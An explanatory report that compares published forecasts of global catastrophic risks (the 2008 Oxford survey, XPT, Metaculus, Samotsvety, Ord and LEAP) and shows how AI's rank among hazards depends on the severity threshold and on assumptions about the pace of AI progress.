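# How AI's rank among global hazards changes when disasters short of extinction are counted

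## What do rankings of global hazards measure?

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously damage human life and welfare worldwide. Lists of such hazards usually include nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence (AI). *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, describes three sources of danger from AI: armies could use it to wage more destructive wars, it could speed up hazardous work in sciences such as biology, and people could lose control of a system that plans better than they do.

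Researchers have ranked global hazards since at least 2008. AI often ranks first when they ask which hazard is most likely to wipe out humanity or take control of the future away from humans. In some of the same studies, nuclear war, pandemics or war in general rank first as the hazard most likely to kill a great many people. Beliefs about AI explain part of this change in order. The rest depends on what researchers chose to measure, which varies between rankings.

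### One hazard, many death tolls

The same hazard can cause disasters of very different sizes. Climate modellers disagree about how much smoke from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere in a nuclear war, and so about how many people would starve afterwards. One team that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites puts the dead at over 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another team expects less soot and a milder outcome. A war that stopped after a few warheads would kill far fewer people. Each toll has its own probability, so the size of the risk from nuclear war depends on which toll is being considered.

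The estimated probability of a disaster depends on how severe it must be to count. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. For the single biggest natural pandemic, the median guesses were a 60% chance of at least 1 million deaths, a 5% chance of at least 1 billion and a 0.05% chance of human extinction. The first figure is 1,200 times the last.

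Figures like the 60% and the 5% are threshold probabilities, meaning the chance that a hazard kills at least a stated number or share of people by a stated date. These probabilities are cumulative, so the 60% covers every pandemic that kills a million people or more, including one that kills everybody. Raising the threshold can therefore only lower the probability or leave it unchanged. The probability falls more steeply for some hazards than for others, so two hazards can change places in the ranking as the threshold rises.

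Rankings also depend on whether a survey counts single events or totals. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about the single biggest pandemic, but about the total killed in all wars up to 2100, including civil wars. Many small wars can together kill a million people, the survey's lowest threshold, which helps explain the median guess of 98% for war at that level.

Another approach ranks hazards by expected deaths, the sum of every possible death toll multiplied by its probability. The idea comes from ordinary risk analysis, where risk is generally the product of probability and magnitude (Baum, in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*). A very unlikely disaster can therefore rank high if it would kill enough people.

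### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction ordinarily means the death of all humans, but forecasters often use a looser definition. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a contest in which participants estimated the chances of various global disasters and debated their estimates. According to the essay *The Extinction Tournament*, the XPT defined "extinction" as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. A series of questions from 2018 on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, used an even looser definition. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the person who wrote the questions, defines "(near) extinction" as a fall in population of at least 10% within 5 years and at least 95% within 25 years. A 95% fall from today's population of a little over 8 billion would leave about 400 million survivors.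 The Metaculus and XPT figures are therefore estimates for quite different events.

Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects the simpler proposal that it means only human extinction. Other examples include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. For AI, the most important example besides extinction is permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control over their future. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class both as existential risks from AI.

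Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so its probability is at least as high as that of extinction and can be much higher. Its death toll can also vary widely. A permanent loss of human control might kill billions of people or hardly anyone, and a table of threshold probabilities would leave out a loss of control that killed no one. Authors do not always distinguish the two terms. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the broad definition but then uses "existential risk" interchangeably with extinction risk, because his review deals only with what could kill everyone.

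### How the death thresholds developed

"Global catastrophe" is a vaguer term than either of these, and some prominent definitions contain no death count. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applies the term to incidents serious enough to harm or set back human civilisation at a global scale, or even to end in extinction. The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy has used a definition that ranges from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to extinction. Other specialists exclude extinction and use the term only for events that kill a substantial fraction of humanity but leave survivors.

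The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković put numbers to the idea of a global catastrophe in 2008, in a book of essays that they edited. According to the text on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page, an earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would be too small to count. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, even if it spared some region entirely. Bostrom and Ćirković saw no need to set an exact cut-off between these two levels. Later writers have tended to treat the higher level as the definition. Baum and ÓhÉigeartaigh both attribute to the book a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion.

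Others set a lower threshold. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, used more than 1 million deaths in a year. One member saw a problem with this threshold, because each of the world's ten leading causes of death, all of them diseases by that member's account, already kills about that many people every year. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) drew on a panel of 272 experts. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to do such harm by 2030. A risk could qualify on financial losses alone, so those figures do not belong in a ranking by lives lost.

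The higher threshold, now dominant in the forecasting literature, is a share of humanity. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) was among the works that adopted it. Gizmodo quotes the report's definition as events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact". The Metaculus questions of 2018 dropped the clause about comparable impact and added a five-year limit. The XPT kept both the tenth and the five years, as did the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI forecasts that the same institute began in 2025. In recent forecasts, then, "global catastrophe" without further qualification means an event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years. A sub-extinction catastrophe is one that leaves survivors.

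Small differences of wording remain. Metaculus asked about a fall in population, so births during the five years can offset some of the deaths. LEAP's spring 2026 survey, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, counts deaths only among people alive at the start of the period, so births don't affect the result. Grey and Segerie refer to about 10% of people being "affected", which need not mean killed.

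A tenth of humanity is now more than 800 million people, which is close to the 1 billion used in the 2008 survey and about eighty times the 10 million used by Bostrom and Ćirković. The choice of threshold can change a forecast greatly. In the same LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI advances.

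### Two invented hazards

A made-up case shows how a ranking can reverse when nobody has changed their mind about anything. Suppose that over the same period hazard A has a 2% chance of killing exactly 10% of people and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Hazard B has a 10% chance of killing exactly 10% of people and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. These chances are separate, so the 2% for A does not include the 1%. To get the cumulative chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies, one adds the two together. (For simplicity, exactly 10% counts as a global catastrophe here.)

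| | Kills 10% of people | Kills everyone | Kills at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Hazard B | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |

B is more than three times as likely as A to cause a global catastrophe, but A is ten times as likely as B to cause extinction. Two people who agree on every number in the table will therefore rank A and B differently if one ranks by the risk of catastrophe (right-hand column) and the other by the risk of extinction (middle column).

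The two hazards differ in their extinction share, the probability that a global catastrophe from a given hazard ends in extinction. This is about 33% for A (1 divided by 3) and about 1% for B (0.1 divided by 10.1). A hazard with a high extinction share tends to move up the list as the threshold rises, because much of its probability lies in the worst outcome.

In this example the order flips as soon as the threshold passes 10% of humanity, because each hazard has only one outcome above that point. Real hazards have tolls of every size, so the order could flip at 1 million deaths, at 4 billion, or never. If one hazard is more likely than another at every threshold, changing the threshold won't reverse their order. Checking a claim that AI moves up or down the list therefore requires numbers for particular hazards.

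Death counts also leave out existential catastrophes that kill no one. If A had a further 1% chance of leaving everyone alive but permanently disempowered, its probability of existential catastrophe would double from 1% to 2%, but every figure in the table would stay the same.

### Who supplies the numbers

Estimates for smaller disasters can start from the historical record. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about two per century. All of them were epidemics, wars or famines. Steinhardt found that, above the 1% level, the frequency of these events was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people killed, so a disaster ten times as deadly was about ten times as rare. That implies one event killing at least 10% of the world's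 population every five centuries, and about a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. The estimate depends on a fitted curve, though, and old records are incomplete.

Almost no recorded disaster has killed 10% of humanity. Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, estimates that the Black Death killed about 10% between 1346 and 1353. Had those deaths fallen evenly over the eight years, only about 6% of humanity would have died in any five. *The Extinction Tournament* estimates that the plague and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20%, over decades, and doubts whether anything in recorded history killed 10% within five years. Modern disasters have killed far smaller shares. Fabiano estimates that COVID-19 killed 0.08% to 0.26% of the world's population up to April 2022 and that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 0.9%, although the highest estimate in the literature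 would put the 1918 figure just over 5%. Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016) observe in *Resetting the frame* that the present generation has never experienced the death of a tenth of humanity. With so few past cases, any probability for a disaster on that scale, from AI or anything else, is a judgment rather than an observed frequency, though models and base rates can inform it.

Most of these judgments come from domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts forecast the hazard they study, as when a nuclear security researcher forecasts nuclear war. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually about politics and economics. The XPT brought together 169 people from the two groups, and they disagreed. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's own summary, reports that the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of global catastrophe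 from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median is crude, but it suggests that the experts also thought a catastrophe was more likely to lead to extinction, at roughly 30% against the superforecasters' 11%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap was especially wide for long-run threats from AI, and that four months of discussion, with incentives for good arguments, did little to narrow it.

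Past accuracy does not settle which group to believe. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields scored almost identically on them. Individual participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risk.

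In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low. Sandberg and Bostrom had advised taking their results "with a grain of salt" for similar reasons, including that vivid examples tend to inflate guesses. Scoring may also distort forecasts of extinction. A user on Metaculus joked that the best strategy is to give extinction the lowest probability allowed, since forecasters who are wrong will not be there to lose points. A commenter on the forum post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* answered that by 2100 the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus will be gone, or its points will have stopped mattering, so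 even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the hope of winning them.

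## Where does AI rank at each level of harm in published forecasts?

Testing whether AI's rank changes with the level of harm requires forecasts in which the same people judged several hazards at more than one level. Few groups have published such forecasts. The 2008 Oxford survey, the XPT and the Metaculus questions come closest. Samotsvety's 2024 figures cover only disasters that kill a million people, and the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimates cover only existential catastrophe.

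These forecasts predate AI's most recent advances. Newer forecasts of AI risk exist, including LEAP's from May and June 2026, but in that survey the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI with all causes combined, not with nuclear war or pandemics individually. Ranking AI against each hazard therefore still requires the older figures.

### From seventh place to joint first in 2008

The informal survey that Sandberg and Bostrom circulated at the Oxford conference in July 2008 asked about eight hazards. The AI question covered only deaths from superintelligent AI, meaning a system far more capable than people, so it left out harm from weaker systems. The table gives the median guesses, with each hazard's rank in brackets. (Molecular nanotechnology, which appears twice, is a hypothetical technology for building things molecule by molecule.)

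| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% (1st) | 30% (1st) | 4% (3rd) |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% (2nd) | 5% (joint 5th) | 0.05% (7th) |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% (joint 3rd) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 2% (4th) |
| All nuclear wars | 30% (joint 3rd) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 1% (5th) |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% (5th) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 5% (joint 1st) |
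| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% (6th) | 1% (joint 7th) | 0.03% (8th) |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% (7th) | 5% (joint 5th) | 5% (joint 1st) |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% (8th) | 1% (joint 7th) | 0.5% (6th) |

AI ranks higher as the level of harm increases because the probabilities of most other hazards fall much further than its own. AI's probability is 10% at the lowest level of harm and 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction. Over the same range, the median for all wars falls from 98% to 4%, and the natural pandemic drops from second place to seventh.

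AI overtakes war, nuclear war and engineered pandemics only at some point above a billion deaths. Its final lead over war is one percentage point, which is too small to rely on much in a survey like this one. The rows also overlap, since "all wars" includes nuclear wars.

Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers from their medians and warned that some blanks may have meant zero. If so, the published medians are too high, perhaps most of all for exotic hazards such as AI and nanotechnology, which sceptics might well have skipped. Sandberg and Bostrom also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a danger more likely when it is split into named parts.

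The list of hazards was not meant to be complete. Several respondents wrote in disasters caused by climate change, which has no rank because it was not listed separately. The report does not say how many people responded. All of them had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe, so they may have been more worried than other specialists.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The XPT used a far more elaborate method. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, swaps these two numbers.) According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers recruited the superforecasters with help from Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. They found the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that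 work on existential risk.

The tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022. Participants first forecast on their own and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, debated the forecasts and collected the strongest arguments for high and low estimates in a shared document. The published figures for AI and nuclear weapons are medians from the last stage, after everyone had had a chance to revise their forecasts.

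The organisers could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, so they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Those whose predictions came closest earned the highest scores.

The next table gives the median chance, by 2100, that each hazard causes a global catastrophe or extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left). Brackets show each hazard's rank among the four.

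| Hazard | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Domain experts: catastrophe | Domain experts: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% (2nd) | 0.38% (1st) | 12% (1st) | 3% (1st) |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% (1st) | 0.074% (2nd) | 8% (2nd) | 0.55% (3rd) |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% (4th) | 0.01% (3rd) | 3% (3rd) | 1% (2nd) |
| Natural pathogens | 1% (3rd) | 0.0018% (4th) | 0.85% (4th) | 0.01% (4th) |

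The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Eighty-eight of them answered each of the four questions about AI and nuclear weapons, so a change in respondents can hardly explain the reversal.

The domain experts rated AI the most likely cause of both catastrophe and extinction. They gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 8% for nuclear weapons, and a 3% chance of causing extinction, compared with 0.55%. AI's lead is proportionally larger for extinction.

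The pathogen figures came from a separate survey. The organisers kept these questions out of the main tournament because they feared that discussing how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity might give somebody dangerous ideas. Participants gave their forecasts without written reasons or debate, once before the tournament and once after it. The table uses the figures from the second round, which 73 superforecasters and only 7 biorisk experts completed.

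That small panel also ranked engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons differently for catastrophe and extinction. Its median forecasts for catastrophe were 3% for engineered pathogens and 8% for nuclear weapons, but for extinction they were 1% and 0.55%. Williams writes that every group in the tournament, including domain experts, considered biological risk the least likely of the three man-made hazards to cause either outcome. The catastrophe medians match this description, but the domain experts' extinction medians do not.

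The main tournament also included a question about pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 4% for an engineered pathogen and 3.63% for a natural one, and the median biorisk expert gave 10.25% and 8.14%. Raising the threshold from 1% of humanity to 10% cut superforecasters' estimate of the risk from engineered pathogens to a fifth. The published AI forecasts start at 10% of humanity, so AI's rank at the 1% level is unknown.

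The organisers also asked participants how they would divide resources among the hazards, and the answers did not simply follow the probabilities participants had given. The surveys, held before and after the tournament, covered an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar reports that AI received the largest share in every case except the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion after the tournament, in which nuclear risk came first and AI second.

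One possible explanation, from Hadshar, is that forecasters thought AI risk was underfunded. The $10,000 and the 100 researchers would have added to existing efforts, so a participant could favour AI because others were neglecting it. That reason didn't apply to the $50 billion question, which involved no existing spending, and superforecasters gave the most to the hazard they thought most likely to kill a tenth of humanity, rather than the one they thought most likely to kill everyone.

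### How firm is the 2022 order?

The "domain experts" in the expert columns are different people in each row. Thirty AI specialists forecast catastrophe from AI (29 of them forecast extinction), 13 nuclear specialists forecast nuclear risk, and 7 biorisk experts forecast pathogen risk. The columns therefore compare how worried each group was about its own subject and do not show how any one group would have ranked the hazards.

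The median forecast for nuclear catastrophe varies little between panels. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 8% from the nuclear specialists, 8% from 45 experts in other fields and 7.24% from 15 people who study existential risk in general. AI's first place depends more on who is asked. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores gave medians of 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, both below the nuclear specialists' figures for nuclear weapons. But five is a tiny sample, and participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates for every hazard, so AI might still rank first if the comparison included only nuclear specialists with similarly high scores.

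Recruitment may have raised the experts' estimates for AI. One reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the full report, which says that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Concern about AI is common in that movement. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

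None of this shows that the superforecasters were right. They earned better reciprocal scores than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another's answers, while both groups predicted the experts' views equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters form a fairly small social circle and have discussed forecasts together a lot, which would help them guess each other's answers whether or not those answers were accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute later found little difference in accuracy between the groups on the short-range questions with known answers.

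The nuclear estimates are also uncertain. Many forecasters start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The most common base rate for nuclear catastrophe was zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice alone could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. For catastrophe, superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first, ahead of AI by a factor of less than two. That lead is well within this uncertainty, as is AI's fivefold lead for extinction.

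Wording can shift very small probabilities even further. Another reader of the announcement pointed to the institute's survey of the public, in which people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that tournament participants were probably less affected, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities, but nobody in the exchange knew how much less. The effect wouldn't change the ranking if it shrank every forecast by the same factor, but it might shrink some more than others.

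### A lead that changed hands on Metaculus

AI's rank in Metaculus forecasts changes with the level of harm. The site combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to users with better records. In the version of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* from about 2021, nuclear war and engineered pathogens each had a 4.18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and AI was just behind at 3.99%. For near extinction (a 95% fall in population), AI was far ahead at 1.88%, compared with 0.29% for nuclear war and 0.17% for engineered pathogens.

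Later updates to the same post moved AI into first place on both measures. The table shows the chance of catastrophe and the rank among these three hazards.

| Hazard | About 2021 | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.99% (3rd) | 3.06% (1st) | 6.16% (1st) |
| Nuclear war | 4.18% (joint 1st) | 1.87% (3rd) | 2.86% (2nd) |
| Engineered pathogens | 4.18% (joint 1st) | 2.21% (2nd) | 1.52% (3rd) |

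AI moved into first place in 2022 because the forecasts for nuclear war and engineered pathogens fell further than its own, which fell by almost a quarter. The AI forecast then doubled by September 2023. By then, the forecast chance of near extinction was 3.39% from AI and 0.06% from nuclear war. The text under the updated table still described nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a major catastrophe, a sentence left over from the older version that does not match the new numbers.

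Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) also includes forecasts of what would cause a global catastrophe if one occurred. In undated snapshots, the community forecast was 30% for AI and 26% for nuclear war. AI's apparent lead is narrow, and the two figures reflect different groups of forecasters, since 384 people had answered the AI question and 244 the nuclear one. Forecasters also disagreed widely about AI, with a range of 10% to 66.6% around the 30%.

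### One million deaths in a year

AI's position is weaker at a much lower threshold of harm. In 2024, seven forecasters from Samotsvety estimated the chance that various hazards would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. These are the eight hazards they considered most likely to do so.

| Hazard | Chance within ten years | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 1st |
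| Natural pandemic | 22% | 2nd |
| The unexpected | 21% | 3rd |
| A third world war | 12% | 4th |
| AI | 10% | 5th |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 6th |
| Unintentional chemical or biological harm | 2.4% | 7th |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 8th |

The "war" row includes a third world war, and "the unexpected" covers anything not on the list. Without those two rows, AI comes third. Nuclear war has no row of its own. Samotsvety mention it among the items they might have forecast if they had had more energy, so their list ranks war ahead of AI but doesn't show how much of the war risk is nuclear.

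Past wars and pandemics have been deadly enough to reach this level, which raises the forecasts for both. Samotsvety count four such pandemics in the past hundred years: COVID-19, HIV/AIDS, and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. That rate of 4% a year implies a chance of about 33% over ten years, but most of the forecasters went lower, for reasons that included better medicine. Climate change ranks low partly because the question requires a million deaths in one year. One forecaster cited a World Health Organization estimate of 250,000 additional deaths a year by 2050.

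The forecasters had no such record to start from for AI, and their six individual forecasts were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. One forecaster showed the calculation behind the 40%. The forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, and the chance of AI causing a million deaths in some year at 70% if superintelligence arrives and 20% if it doesn't. The total is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%.

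Samotsvety combined the forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which very low forecasts pull down more than they would an ordinary average. An ordinary average of the six AI forecasts is about 17%. AI still ranks fifth when ordinary averages are used for all the published forecasts, since they also raise war to 25%, natural pandemics to 23% and a third world war to 18%.

One event could count under several headings. If an AI invented a biological weapon and somebody used it in a third world war, the deaths would count under all three, so the rows cannot be added up to give a total risk. The rows also do not separate AI from war very clearly. The forecaster who gave AI 40% assumed that wars fought with AI would count towards AI's figure, while another was unsure whether they should.

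Some of the forecasts for war also include risk from AI. One forecaster put the chance of a war deadly enough to count at about 60% if superintelligence arrives, because it would destabilise the world, and at about 25% if it does not. With a 40% chance of superintelligence, the overall chance of such a war is 39%, well above the group's figure of 23%. Some of war's lead over AI is therefore risk that the same forecasters might also have attributed to AI.

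### Existential catastrophe alone

Ord's estimates cover the other end of the scale of harm. *The Precipice* (2020) gives his personal judgment of the chance that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. McAleese (2022) gives the main figures in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*

| Hazard | Chance within a century | Rank among these |
|---|---|---|
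| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1st |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 2nd |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | joint 3rd |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | joint 3rd |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 5th |

Ord also gave 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made risks and 1 in 50 for a group of other risks that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopias. His total for all causes was 1 in 6.

Ord thought AI was a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the XPT's superforecasters thought it was about five times as likely to cause extinction. These ratios are not strictly comparable, because existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, and Ord's AI figure could include futures in which most people survive. The order below AI differs too. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas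 the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction.

Ord warned that the figures show only the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Engineered pandemics could overtake AI within those limits, since AI's risk could be as low as about 3% and theirs as high as 10%. Nuclear war could not, because tripling its risk and cutting AI's to a third would still leave AI's about eleven times as high.

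The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* doubts that anyone can be as precise as Ord's numbers imply, and suggests that some could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. It also calls "unaligned AI" ambiguous. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power, and it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 estimate covers them. If it doesn't, his total for AI would be higher. Ord's estimates tied nuclear war with climate change, but in *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had increased since Russia's invasion of Ukraine while the risk from climate change was falling.

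AI ranks fifth on Samotsvety's list and first on Ord's, but the two ranks are not directly comparable because different people made the lists, for different periods and with different categories. Neither list alone can show whether the order changes with severity, because Samotsvety gave no figures for extinction in this exercise and Ord's list has none for smaller disasters.

### Which groups reverse the order

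| Forecast | Leader at the lower level | AI's rank there | AI's rank for extinction or existential catastrophe | Does AI rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 2008 | All wars (1 million deaths) | 7th of 8 | Joint 1st | Yes |
| Metaculus, about 2021 | Nuclear war and engineered pathogens (10% of people) | 3rd | 1st (near extinction) | Yes |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Nuclear weapons (10% of people) | 2nd | 1st | Yes |
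| XPT domain experts, 2022 | AI (10% of people) | 1st | 1st | No |
| Metaculus, September 2023 | AI (10% of people) | 1st | 1st (near extinction) | No |
| Samotsvety, 2024 | War (1 million deaths) | 5th | No figure | Unknown |
| Ord, 2020 | No figure | No figure | 1st | Unknown |

Every forecast of extinction or existential catastrophe in the table ranks AI first or joint first, so the forecasts differ on AI's rank only for smaller disasters. AI's lower rank is clearest at a million deaths. In the 2008 survey, war was rated almost ten times as likely as AI to kill that many people, and in Samotsvety's forecasts it was more than twice as likely.

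The evidence that AI ranks below the leading hazard is much weaker for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. On Metaculus, AI trailed by 0.19 percentage points in 2021, and that gap disappeared within about a year. Superforecasters put AI further behind, by 1.87 points, but their AI estimate would only have to double to close the gap. The XPT's AI specialists gave an estimate for AI more than five times as high as the superforecasters'.

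## Does the order depend on the time window and on how fast AI advances?

Doubling the XPT superforecasters' estimate for an AI catastrophe would have closed the gap with nuclear weapons. Assumptions about how fast AI will improve and how many years the forecast covers can change an AI estimate by much more than that. Rankings often leave both unstated.

### Slow and rapid progress

The most direct evidence on speed comes from the ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panel members forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity under different scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median forecasts.

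| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

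The institute also asked how likely a catastrophe of the same size was from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the probability at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute then calculated AI's share of the total risk in each respondent's answers. The median share was about 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

An expert who attributes 67% of the risk to AI ranks it first, because only 33% is left for all other hazards combined, including nuclear war and pandemics. In the slow scenario, where AI's share is 30%, its rank depends on how the other 70% is divided. If nuclear war accounted for 40% of the total, pandemics for 20% and other hazards for 10%, AI would come second. If nuclear war and pandemics accounted for 25% each and other hazards for the remaining 20%, AI would come first. The published results do not break down the non-AI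 share by hazard, so they give no full ranking in either scenario and do not establish AI's rank in the slow one.

AI's lead under rapid progress also depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. The institute's summary uses both "AI-related" and "directly caused by AI", which mean different things. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. On that view, a pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen could count towards AI's total, whereas another ranking might list it under engineered pandemics. Experts who gave AI a smaller share rejected this argument and saw the main non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right.

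Rapid progress seems to increase AI's share of the total risk by adding AI risk, while the risk from other causes stays about the same. Subtracting the median for AI from the median for all causes is crude, but it leaves about 5% for other causes by 2100 under rapid progress. Under slow progress, if AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%, leaving about 4.7% for other causes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of weekly forecasts made by a group of AI models, may fill some of the gaps. It covers total catastrophic risk, AI-related catastrophes and biological risk, and how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The institute's list of topics does not include nuclear war.

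### Which scenario fits the evidence of late 2026

In 2025, LEAP's experts leaned slightly towards slow progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality, and 28% to choose the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities, but corrected this after readers pointed out that they were predicted shares of votes. The rapid scenario was demanding, as it included AI that outcompetes any human software engineer, condenses years of research into days or weeks, and independently develops new cures for cancer.

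AI has since moved faster than most forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026 about the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

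Other forecasters have made the same error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, but only slightly.

By November there were signs that AI was speeding up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate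 slowdown.

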